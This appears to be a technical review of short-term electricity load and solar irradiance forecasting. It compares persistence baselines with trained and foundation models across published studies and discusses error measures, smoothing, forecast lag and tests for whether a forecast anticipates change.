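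|---|---|
| 1 minute | 22% |
| 5 minutes | 52% |
| 15 minutes | 70% |
| 60 minutes | 84% |

Persistence is hard to improve on at the top of the evening peak and the bottom of the overnight trough, because load usually changes very little then. A trained model should have most of its advantage during the morning and evening ramps.

Data from Italy's transmission grid allow a rough estimate of persistence's error at one hour. *Day Ahead Electric Load Forecast* (Wood, Ogliari and colleagues, 2023) used ten years of hourly load with a peak of 59,700 MW. The autocorrelation at seven days was 0.89, and seasonal persistence had an RMSE of 3,594 MW. If that forecast copied the previous week, its mean squared error is about 2V(1 − r), where V is the load's variance and r is the autocorrelation, so the load's standard deviation is about 7,700 MW.

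If a daily sine wave accounted for two-thirds of the variance in load, its hourly changes alone would give persistence an RMSE of about 1,600 MW one hour ahead. If it accounted for all of the variance, the RMSE would be 2,000 MW. The two neural networks that Wood and colleagues trained had RMSEs of 1,580 and 1,952 MW when forecasting 24 hours ahead. On a national grid, repeating the last hour's load may therefore be no more accurate than using a trained forecast issued a day earlier.

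This estimate also helps to interpret Za'ter and Hodge's Texas results, in which the best model, TimesFM, had an hour-ahead MAE of 1.01% of peak load. The estimated RMSE of 1,600 MW is 2.7% of the Italian peak, which corresponds to an MAE of about 2.5% if the load follows a sine wave. If the Texas load changes as much from hour to hour relative to its peak, TimesFM's error is about 40% of persistence's.

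Neither study tested a forecast that repeats the last hour's load, so these figures are estimates. The Texas data include five-minute load for eight zones and the whole system, so researchers could use them to measure how the error of a persistence forecast grows as the horizon lengthens from five minutes to an hour.

### Two households in 2014

*Household Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Veit, Goebel and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known support for the claim that persistence is hard to beat on household load. The team made 16,038 forecasts for two households, one in Bavaria and one in the United States, using data at 15-, 30- or 60-minute resolution and horizons from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

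They compared persistence with four methods:

- ARIMA, which predicts from past values and past forecast errors
- BATS and TBATS, two forms of exponential smoothing that allow for daily cycles
- a small neural network

The table gives the average percentage errors (MAPE) on weekdays. They appear to combine all horizons and resolutions, so they are not hour-ahead errors.

| Method | Bavarian household | US household |
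|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 7.2 | 66.1 |
| Neural network | 10.6 | 134.6 |
| TBATS | 11.9 | 60.8 |
| BATS | 16.1 | 60.7 |
| ARIMA | 32.3 | 69.9 |

For the US household, persistence was accurate at short horizons with 15-minute data, but BATS, TBATS and the neural network all beat it with 30- and 60-minute data. That includes hour-ahead forecasts from hourly data, so even this study doesn't show that a one-hour lag is generally hard to beat in a home.

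Persistence did well in the Bavarian household because the load hardly changed. The sensors covered selected appliances, such as the fridge, the washing machine and some of the lights, and 70% of the readings were between 25 and 30 watts. A constant forecast of 27 watts would have been within 10% of all those readings. The measured load averaged 44 watts on weekdays, about an eighth of the average in the Edinburgh homes.

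The error measure, MAPE, also favoured persistence. If a model forecasts the 44-watt average while the appliances draw 27 watts, its percentage error is 63%. If persistence forecasts 27 watts and the washing machine raises the load to 500 watts, its percentage error is 95%, although the error in watts is 28 times as large. A method that usually repeats the low background load therefore scores well on MAPE even if it misses every peak. MAE or RMSE might have given a different ranking.

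The trained methods had little chance to learn the households' habits. Veit and colleagues used automatic settings to fit them to three to seven days of data. For the errors in the table, a model forecasting a Tuesday had trained on only three earlier Tuesdays. The longest unbroken record was about six weeks for the Bavarian household and two weeks for the American one. The thousands of forecasts overlap and come from these short records, so they provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separate forecasts would.

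They also tried forecasting each appliance separately with ARIMA and adding up the results. This reduced the average error from 43.3% to 28.7% in the Bavarian household but raised it from 76.3% to 78.0% in the American one. They limited their conclusion to methods used "without further refinement" and described the study as exploratory.

### Four hours ahead in three buildings

Kychkin and Chasparis (2025), in *Hourly Short Term Load Forecasting for Residential Buildings and Energy Communities*, tested forecasts for three residential buildings in Wels, Austria. Their "hourly" models forecast the next four hours and update every four hours. The most accurate of their "persistence" forecasts averages the load at the same time of day over the previous ten days, which is closer to a recent climatology. None of the persistence forecasts simply repeats the last reading.

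The table gives RMSE relative to the average load in 2016.

| Model | Day ahead | Up to 4 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day average | 0.621 | not listed |
| LSTM | 0.653 | not tested |
| SARIMA (ARIMA with a daily cycle) | 0.634 | 0.671 |
| Holt–Winters exponential smoothing | 0.678 | 0.773 |
| PAR | 0.543 | 0.529 |
| SPR | 0.682 | 0.464 |

PAR is a weighted sum of the last four readings and the ten-day average. SPR is a regression that uses the load on earlier days, the type of day and summaries of recent consumption, such as the energy used in the past hour. It can learn, for example, that a household that has already done its morning cooking will probably use less electricity in the next few hours.

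The ten-day average uses no data from the current day, so its error should be about the same at four hours as a day ahead. SPR's four-hour RMSE is 25% lower than that error. At four hours, SARIMA and Holt–Winters did worse than both the ten-day average and their own day-ahead versions. More recent data should not make a well-fitted model less accurate, so these two results probably reflect how the models were set up.

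PAR's scores also need some caution because its formula uses the load 15 minutes before the target time, which a forecaster has measured only for the first step. For later steps, the forecaster has to substitute earlier forecasts. If the test used actual readings throughout, PAR's scores are for a 15-minute forecast. The four-hour version of SPR avoids this problem by taking its recent inputs from the last update.

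Kychkin and Chasparis conclude that simple persistence models can outperform LSTMs and boosted decision trees. For these buildings, that conclusion rests on ten-day averages used to forecast load a day ahead. They did not test the last hour's load as a forecast on its own, so their results are little evidence of how well it would perform. The PAR and SPR results do suggest that recent readings are useful when a model combines them with the daily pattern.

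### Day-ahead forecasts for homes

With more data, trained models usually beat forecasts that simply copy the load from past days. *The Forecastability of Underlying Building Electricity Demand from Time Series Data* (Khalil, McGough and colleagues, 2023) compares daily and weekly seasonal persistence with linear regression and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Each method was used to forecast the next day's load for 500 residential buildings in London from half-hourly readings.

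| Method with the lowest RMSE | Buildings |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 272 |
| Linear regression | 217 |
| Daily or weekly seasonal persistence | 10 |

The trained models received 36 inputs, including weather for the day being forecast, while the simple forecasts used only past load. The count also doesn't show how large the wins were, and RMSE puts seasonal persistence at a disadvantage in a single home. If the washing machine ran at 18:00 yesterday and runs at 20:00 today, a forecast that copies yesterday's load is wrong at both times (the "double penalty" that the next section explains). A smoother forecast avoids much of that squared error without predicting when the machine will run.

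A comparison by mean absolute error (MAE) also favours a trained model over persistence. Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2025), in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, forecast hourly load from midnight to midnight for London homes. They trained an LSTM, its newer variant xLSTM and a transformer on a year of data to minimise MAE. For single homes, the average MAE was 57.3% of mean load with weekly seasonal persistence and 48.6% with the transformer. This 15% improvement is less certain than the result for larger groups, because they tested only 20 single homes and the errors varied widely.

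These studies show that household load contains patterns a model can learn from a year of readings. Veit and colleagues could not have tested this with their records. The studies don't overturn the 2014 result for 15-minute forecasts, because they used longer horizons and different reference forecasts.

Time-series foundation models may remove the need for that year of local data. Meyer and colleagues tested several on short-term forecasts for more than 300 German and British homes. Without training on those homes, the models were about as accurate as transformers trained for the task, and some were better when given a longer history. The comparison doesn't show how much either kind of model improves on persistence.

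Meyer and colleagues also checked which household datasets the foundation models had been trained on. Chronos, TimesFM and several others were trained on the Portuguese electricity data that ChandraMohan later used for three of eight series in the study of reference forecasts. The London smart-meter data were in the training sets of Chronos and four other model families. High scores on such data may partly reflect memorization, so Meyer and colleagues used other datasets where they could and excluded any model trained on the dataset being tested.

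### How errors fall as homes are pooled

Moosbrugger and colleagues repeated their day-ahead test on groups of up to 100 homes, with 20 groups of each size. The table gives MAE as a percentage of mean load. The last column compares the best of the three neural networks with weekly seasonal persistence.

| Homes | Weekly seasonal persistence | Best neural network | MAE skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 15% |
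| 2 | 45.0 | 36.5 | 19% |
| 10 | 24.9 | 21.1 | 15% |
| 50 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 15% |
| 100 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 18% |

If homes' errors were independent, pooling 100 homes would divide the RMSE by ten. The MAE of seasonal persistence fell by a factor of only 5.7, from 57.3% to 10.1%. Shared errors explain part of the difference. Moosbrugger and colleagues found the largest daily errors at Christmas, when many households depart from their routines together. Another part comes from comparing the MAE with the RMSE. A single home's errors include many small misses and a few huge ones, and pooling makes them more even, so the MAE falls more slowly than the RMSE.

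Pooling cut the errors sharply but barely changed the neural network's skill relative to weekly seasonal persistence. In the hour-ahead example, pooling made persistence easier to beat because it exposed a daily cycle that persistence ignores. Weekly seasonal persistence already includes that cycle, so pooling reduces its error and the network's by about the same factor.

Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, compared foundation models with tree-based models on 54 energy series at horizons of one to three days. They measured error as RMSE divided by the mean absolute value of each series. Chronos-2, with weather and calendar inputs, had a median error of 0.038 on load from national grids, California and industrial sites, but 0.791 on household load. When they pooled household, industrial or vehicle-charging profiles, the error fell consistently as the group grew.

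Part of that gap exists because household load varies more. The standard deviation is about 0.18 times the mean for system load and 0.9 to 2.4 times the mean for individual homes. A constant forecast equal to the mean would have errors of the same size. By this rough comparison, Chronos-2's error is about a fifth of the constant forecast's on grid and industrial load, and between a third and nine-tenths of it on homes.

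Weather and calendar inputs made little difference to forecasts for homes. Chronos-2 had a median error of 0.785 without them and 0.791 with them. A version of XGBoost that predicts the whole horizon at once reached 0.783 after training on each series. Obermeier and colleagues did not include a persistence forecast, so their benchmark shows how forecast difficulty varies with the kind of load but not how much skill the models have over persistence. They say Simeone's earlier test of foundation models on load covered only one dataset.

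Local grids lie between homes and national systems. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) covers 200 German low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply a street or a few buildings, each serving 36 housing units on average. In four-day forecasts, foundation models, particularly Chronos-2, outperformed six other methods, including one that averaged the load on the same weekday over the last four weeks.

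That test used weather forecasts made only one to three hours ahead, which an operator would not have four days in advance. This matters because many of the feeders also carry rooftop solar power, so their net load (consumption minus solar output) can change with the clouds. A forecaster at this level therefore faces some of the same problems as a solar forecaster.

### Buildings, factories and grids a day ahead

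How much a trained model can gain depends on more than pooling. Wood and colleagues used an LSTM to forecast seven very different loads exactly 24 hours ahead, with and without a decomposition that splits past load into slow and fast oscillations. Their seasonal persistence forecast copied the load from the previous day or week, whichever had the lower error in the training data. The table gives the RMSE skill scores.

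| Load | Error of seasonal persistence (% of peak) | LSTM alone | LSTM with decomposition | LSTM with decomposition, against SARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 10 | 3% | 14% | 10% |
| First hotel | 4.1 | 15% | 18% | −6.3% |
| Second hotel | 7.5 | 25% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Factory | 4.6 | −0.6% | 24% | 73% |
| Vehicle-charging station | 15 | 54% | 63% | 54% |
| Distribution network | 3.1 | 12% | 32% | 32% |
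| Italian transmission grid | 6.0 | 46% | 56% | 63% |

The paper's headline skill range of −6.3% to 73% comes entirely from the last column. At the factory, SARIMA had an RMSE of 1,697 kW, almost three times the 595 kW of seasonal persistence. The 73% skill is therefore due more to SARIMA's poor forecasts than to the LSTM's accuracy. Against seasonal persistence, the full method's skill was 24%, and without the decomposition it was slightly below zero.

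The factory's load had an autocorrelation of only 0.45 at a lag of one day but 0.93 at seven days, because its weekends differ from its working days. Copying the load from a week earlier captures that schedule without training a model. Wood and colleagues conclude that modern machine learning doesn't always beat such a copy when the forecaster chooses the lag well.

The charging station has 54 charging points, but usually fewer than ten cars are charging at once, so its load is one of the least pooled in the table. The LSTM nevertheless had its highest skill there. Drivers don't arrive at the same minute every week, so a forecast that copies an earlier day puts many arrivals at the wrong time.

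The scores without the decomposition are the safer guide. The decomposition fits curves through the record's peaks and troughs, both before and after a given moment, so later readings can affect the inputs unless the forecaster repeats the decomposition at every forecast origin using only earlier data.

Bai and colleagues forecast regional load in the United Kingdom and Ireland with a model based on decision trees, and compared it with persistence, smart climatology and a linear combination of the two. The horizons were whole numbers of days, from one to 30, so the daily cycle did not affect persistence. The tree-based model had the lowest error in almost all cases, which agrees with the results for the two networks in the table.

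### Training data and the value of lower errors

A trained model's advantage can disappear when data are scarce. Moosbrugger and colleagues varied the training period for groups of 50 homes and tested every model on October to December 2013. The models in this table were also trained on artificial German load profiles before they were trained on the London data.

| Training data | Weekly seasonal persistence | Best neural network |
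|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| 4 months | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| 6 months | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| 9 months | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| 12 months | 12.8% | 10.8% |

With six months of training data or less, copying last week's load (seasonal persistence) was more accurate. Moosbrugger and colleagues suggest that new energy communities, groups of households that manage their electricity together, start with seasonal persistence and switch after nine months.

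However, the season of the training data may matter as much as the amount. The six months before October run from April to September, so the models trained on them had no winter data before a test that ended in December. The nine-month period added January to March. A community that starts collecting data in October might need a different amount before a trained model is worthwhile.

Large models were unnecessary in this test. A transformer with about 200 adjustable parameters had an error of 10.8%, compared with 11.2% for one with about 80,000. A nearest-neighbour method, which averages the 40 most similar hours in the record, also had an error of 11.2% with a year of data.

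The lower errors also saved little money. Moosbrugger and colleagues simulated a shared battery that charged and discharged according to each day's load forecast and Austrian electricity prices. For groups of 100 homes, savings ranged only from 8.28% to 8.39% across all forecasting methods, although the best network's error was 18% below that of seasonal persistence. The battery's schedule depended mainly on prices, which the exchange publishes a day in advance. The researchers expect forecast accuracy to matter more when a battery has to limit peak load or help a community use more of its own electricity.

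## Why trained models copy the last value or smooth it away

Many trained solar models beat smart persistence on RMSE and still miss almost every ramp. Both results can occur because most of the networks learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the sun stays clear. Irradiance in ten minutes will be 700 W/m² if it does and 200 W/m² if it doesn't. The average is 550 W/m², a value that cannot occur.

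| Forecast (W/m²) | Expected RMSE (W/m²) | Expected MAE (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 274 | 150 |
| 550 | 229 | 210 |

The general proof is short, and *Lossless Compression* (2025) includes a version of it. If y is the outcome and f the forecast, the expected squared error changes with f at a rate of 2(f − average of y), which is zero when f equals the average. The average covers all the outcomes that could follow the model's inputs. A model trained on absolute error learns the median instead, which is 700 in this example.

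When the last reading is the main input, the average outcome lies between that reading and the mean, and is closer to the reading when the autocorrelation is higher. Forecasts of this average vary less than the outcomes do. If the autocorrelation is 0.8 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 MW, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 MW and the errors have one of 6 MW (8² + 6² = 10²).

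Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove in *Expectations vs. Realities* that when the inputs leave some uncertainty, no single-valued forecast can both minimise mean square error and have the same distribution as the outcomes. A larger network would therefore not remove the conflict.

The less predictable a series is, the flatter its best forecast. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* that when a forecast is scaled to minimise squared error, its standard deviation equals the outcomes' standard deviation times the correlation between forecast and outcomes. They noticed the effect when foundation models gave almost flat forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 US shares. The flatness largely disappeared when the models forecast the same shares' trading volume, which is more predictable.

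A forecaster can get more realistic variation by giving up some accuracy. In tests on nine real datasets, Green and colleagues found that letting mean square error rise by up to 5% typically brought the distribution of forecasts 17% closer to that of the outcomes. But realistic variation doesn't show that a model can predict changes. On a stationary series, persistence forecasts have exactly the right distribution because they are past readings.

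### Ten minutes late near Paris

A forecast based mainly on the last reading also lags behind the data. Suppose the clear-sky index averages 0.7 and has a ten-minute autocorrelation of 0.8. When the index is 0.9, the best ten-minute-ahead forecast from the last reading is 0.86. If a cloud then lowers the index to 0.3, the forecast falls to 0.38, but only for times at least ten minutes after the cloud arrived.

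A longer window of readings can add to the delay. *L-Drive* (2026) explains that readings from before a sudden change leave the window gradually and hold the forecast near its old level until they are gone.

Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2021) showed this in *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images*. They trained four networks on sky photographs from an observatory near Paris, along with recent irradiance and the sun's position. The training data came from 2017, and the networks forecast irradiance ten minutes ahead in 2019.

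To measure delay, the researchers stretched and squeezed the time axis of each forecast until it matched the observations as closely as possible. They compared how much of this distortion corrected late forecasts and how much corrected early ones. The last column of the table gives the share that corrected late forecasts, for networks trained on squared error.

| Forecast | RMSE skill | MAE skill | Late share of time distortion |
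|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 18.1% | −3.7% | 67% |
| CNN with LSTM | 19.2% | 3.1% | 67% |
| 3D-CNN | 19.7% | 5.8% | 75% |
| ConvLSTM | 20.4% | 6.2% | 82% |
| Smart persistence | 0% | 0% | 90% |

On one July morning, all four networks predicted a peak ten minutes too late, as smart persistence did. On a May morning with scattered cloud, smart persistence predicted high irradiance when it was low, and vice versa. The networks avoided the largest errors by forecasting values in between. Paletta and colleagues concluded that the networks behaved like a "very smart persistence model".

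But the networks must have used more than the last reading. Pulling the last index value towards the mean by a fixed fraction gives an RMSE skill of 20% only if the autocorrelation is about 0.3. An autocorrelation that low is implausible over ten minutes, since it was about 0.76 over a whole hour at the South American sites. Like the transformer in *SolarBench*, the networks may have gained skill by recognising the type of sky, without predicting when a particular cloud would cover the sun.

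### Models that forecast the sky itself

Paletta and colleagues suggested penalising delay during training, including more examples of sudden change, or predicting future images of the sky. *ECLIPSE* (Paletta, Hu and colleagues, 2021) takes the last approach with a network of the same name, which predicts a series of future sky states and converts each one into an irradiance value and a map of sun, cloud and clear sky. To predict the maps accurately, the network has to learn where the clouds are going.

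They tested it at the same observatory, using photographs but no irradiance readings as input. The table shows the results for forecasts ten minutes ahead, with distortion given as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Forecast | RMSE skill | Late distortion | Early distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| ConvLSTM | 19.4% | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| TimeSFormer | 19.8% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
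| PhyDNet | 21.8% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| ECLIPSE | 24.0% | 7.5% | 4.4% |

ECLIPSE anticipated some events, including a sharp drop on the same May morning that the earlier networks had smoothed over. But averaged over many sequences, its late distortion was only about 10% lower than smart persistence's. Training it without the sky maps reduced its skill by only about two percentage points.

The researchers found that the four main patterns ECLIPSE had learned were the amount of cloud, how patchy it was, and the sun's horizontal and vertical position, all of which are visible in a single photograph. They also cite another team's network that forecast average irradiance 10 to 20 minutes ahead with a skill of 25%, using one photograph and no information about cloud motion. High RMSE skill is therefore weak evidence that a model has tracked the clouds.

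Newer models can generate several possible futures, so the effect of averaging is easy to measure. A single future from Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul's model had an RMSE of 134.6 W/m², worse than smart persistence at 127.4, while the average of ten futures had an RMSE of 104.1. The model therefore beat smart persistence on RMSE only after averaging, although the average could not have been that accurate unless the individual futures contained useful information.

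Averaging several possible futures hides the ramps in each one, but their spread can still warn an operator of a ramp. The model's 90% range averaged 87 W/m² wide in calm periods and 417 W/m² wide when irradiance was about to change by more than 200 W/m² within two minutes. The width correlated at 0.85 with the size of the largest change. However, the range contained the outcome only about 60% of the time during ramps. The researchers also averaged the width over the 16-minute forecast, so the correlation doesn't show that the model predicted when the change would come.

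### Skill that came from smoothing

Lorenzo, Holmgren and Cronin (2015), in *Irradiance Forecasts based on an Irradiance Monitoring Network*, found a similar effect in forecasts made without a neural network. They combined readings from 16 sensors around Tucson, Arizona, into a map of the clear-sky index and moved the map with the forecast wind. Where the shifted map had no data, they used the average of all the sensors.

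The skill over smart persistence was about 20% from five minutes to two hours ahead. This surprised the researchers, because clouds usually crossed the network in 10 to 20 minutes. To explain it, they split the error into parts:

RMSE² = F² + O² − 2cFO + B²

F and O are the standard deviations of the forecasts and observations, c is the correlation between them, and B is the average error. If c is small, reducing F reduces the RMSE. Suppose O is 100 W/m², c is 0.4 and B is zero. A forecast that varies as much as the observations has an RMSE of 110 W/m². Halving its variation around the mean reduces the RMSE to 92 W/m², a skill of 16% relative to the first forecast, although the new forecast contains no new information.

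Beyond about 30 minutes, the Tucson forecast was almost the same as the average of all the sensors. Lorenzo and colleagues therefore claimed meaningful skill only up to 30 minutes and attributed the skill at longer horizons mainly to smoothing. They advise comparing skill scores only between forecasts with similar average errors and similar variation.

Averaging the sensors also raised the correlation with the observations, so the later skill was not entirely an effect of scale. The average is still the better choice for an operator who wants a low RMSE two hours ahead, but it won't show when a cloud will arrive.

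The network did predict clouds when a sensor was in the right place. On a day when a single layer of cloud moved in from the southwest, one upwind sensor greatly improved the forecast about seven minutes ahead. Removing that sensor eliminated the improvement.

### The double penalty

Smoothing also reduces forecast error for household load, where many peaks are short. Suppose a home uses no power except for an isolated 3 kW peak at 18:00. A forecast that places the peak at 19:00 misses by 3 kW at both hours, which forecasters call the double penalty. A flat forecast of zero misses by 3 kW only at 18:00.

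One-hour persistence always makes both errors on such a peak, because it forecasts zero for 18:00 and copies the peak to 19:00. Its RMSE over the day is 0.87 kW, compared with 0.61 kW for the flat forecast. The flat forecast therefore has an RMSE skill of 29% and an MAE skill of 50% over persistence, even though it never predicts the peak.

Longer peaks favour persistence. If the load stays at 3 kW for four hours, one-hour persistence is still wrong only twice, in the first hour of the peak and the hour after it ends, while the flat forecast is wrong four times. The two tie when the peak lasts twice as long as the forecast horizon, which is two hours in this case.

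A smooth forecast can also reflect a household's habits. If a one-hour peak of 3 kW is equally likely at 18:00, 19:00 or 20:00, forecasting 1 kW for each hour gives a total squared error of 6, compared with 9 for the flat forecast and an average of 12 for forecasting the full peak at 19:00. But a battery controller relying on the 1 kW forecast would prepare for only a third of the actual peak.

*A new error measure for forecasts* (Haben, Ward and colleagues, 2014) proposes an error measure that lets each forecast value shift by a limited time before it is compared with the actual load. The paper tests the measure on half-hourly load from 600 British homes, allowing shifts of up to an hour and a half either way. One forecast copied the previous week's load, and another averaged past weeks after aligning their peaks. The table shows how many of these forecasts beat a flat forecast of the previous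 week's average load.

| Result against the flat forecast | Last week's load | Aligned average |
|---|---|---|
| Better without any time shift | 105 | 360 |
| Better only with time shifts | 270 | 208 |
| No better even with time shifts | 225 | 32 |

The researchers raised errors to the fourth power to emphasise peaks, so the counts would differ for MAE or RMSE. If the measure allows forecast values to move by an hour and a half, a one-hour persistence forecast can be shifted back onto the actual load and appear almost perfect. The measure can test whether a model anticipates changes in load only if the allowed shift is much shorter than the forecast horizon.

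### Four tests for anticipation

To check whether a forecast does more than copy or smooth past readings, researchers should first remove the daily cycle, for example by using the clear-sky index. Otherwise, a forecast based only on the time of day can do well on the check.

The table compares three ten-minute forecasts for an invented plant whose output has a standard deviation of 10 MW and a ten-minute autocorrelation of 0.8. The pulled copy is 80% of the last reading plus 20% of the mean. The third forecast also uses camera images, which explain half the variance that the last reading leaves unexplained.

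| | Persistence | Pulled copy | With camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (MW) | 6.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the last reading | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation relative to the outcome's | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Share of the variance in actual changes explained | 0% | 10% | 55% |

**Correlation at shifted times.** The researcher correlates the forecasts with the outcomes at the target time, then with readings from progressively earlier times. If the correlation is highest when the shift equals the horizon, the forecast mostly follows the last reading. Pulling a copy towards the mean does not change its correlations, so the delay is still detectable after smoothing.

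A forecast can fail this test and still anticipate some changes. If a forecast makes the best use of its inputs, including the last reading, and has a correlation of c with the outcome, then its correlation with the last reading is r/c, where r is the autocorrelation. It correlates more strongly with the outcome only if c² exceeds r, which happens when its mean square error is less than half that of persistence (an RMSE skill above 29%). Few of the solar models in the earlier comparisons were that good, so a delay alone does not prove that a model learned nothing about the future.

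A forecast has the best scale when the ratio of its standard deviation to the outcome's equals its correlation with the outcome. A smaller ratio means the forecast is too smooth, and a larger one means it varies too much. Persistence has a ratio of 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the correlation.

**Ramp recall.** In *SolarBench*, persistence caught more ramps than the transformer just by repeating old fluctuations. The share of ramps a forecast catches therefore needs to be reported with the number of false alarms and persistence's own score.

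To **regress actual changes on predicted changes**, the researcher subtracts the last reading from both the outcome and the forecast, then fits a straight line. A slope of 1 means that the predicted changes are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large. If the slope is 1 and the average error is zero, the share of variance explained equals the MSE skill over persistence. Persistence always predicts no change, so no slope can be fitted for it.

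The pulled copy, which moves the last reading toward the mean, also has a slope of 1, because readings above the mean tend to fall and readings below it tend to rise. Adding the last reading to the regression separates this effect from anticipation. The pulled copy then explains nothing further, while the camera forecast explains half of the remaining variance. This also prevents measurement error in the last reading, which enters both the predicted and actual changes, from creating a false relationship.

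### Predicting a correction to the last value

Some models predict the change from the last reading and add it back:

forecast = last reading + predicted change

One of the two outputs in Hamlyn and colleagues' GateFormer works this way, and Katiyar and colleagues' IMPACT predicts a correction to smart persistence. Outside energy, *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) uses the same approach for hourly smoke pollution from California wildfires, and reports persistence separately to show how much the learned correction adds.

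Researchers often limit how strongly a model responds to its inputs, to stop it from fitting noise. This limit pulls forecasts towards the average if the model predicts the level directly, and towards the last reading, which is the persistence forecast, if it predicts the change from that reading.

Suppose this restraint makes each model learn only half the response it should have learned. The table shows the resulting RMSE for a series with a standard deviation of 10 MW.

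| Autocorrelation | Persistence (MW) | Model of the level (MW) | Model of the change (MW) | Best possible from the last reading (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.16 | 5.68 | 3.13 | 3.12 |
| 0.2 | 12.65 | 9.85 | 10.58 | 9.80 |

Predicting the change is safer than predicting the level when the autocorrelation is above 0.5, and the reverse is true below it. Persistence beats climatology above the same threshold. For a load with a strong daily cycle, the model should predict a correction to the sum of the last reading and the usual change for that hour, so that it does not have to relearn the cycle.

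In the ECLIPSE study, Paletta and colleagues tested both targets, with and without the measured irradiance as an input.

| Input | Target | Skill, 2 minutes | Skill, 10 minutes | Late distortion, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Irradiance | 10.2% | 24.0% | 7.5% |
| Photographs | Change | 9.2% | 24.4% | 7.7% |
| Photographs and irradiance | Irradiance | 17.6% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| Photographs and irradiance | Change | 18.5% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

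Giving the network the measured irradiance helped much more than changing the target, especially two minutes ahead. This is probably because how much irradiance is likely to change depends on its current level. It can fall by 500 W/m² from 700, but not from 150.

If the last reading is among the inputs, a perfectly trained model would give the same forecast whether it was trained to predict the next value or the change from the last one, because the average change plus the last reading is exactly the average outcome. The choice of target matters when training is imperfect or data are scarce, because a model that has learned little repeats the last value if it predicts changes and forecasts the average if it predicts values.
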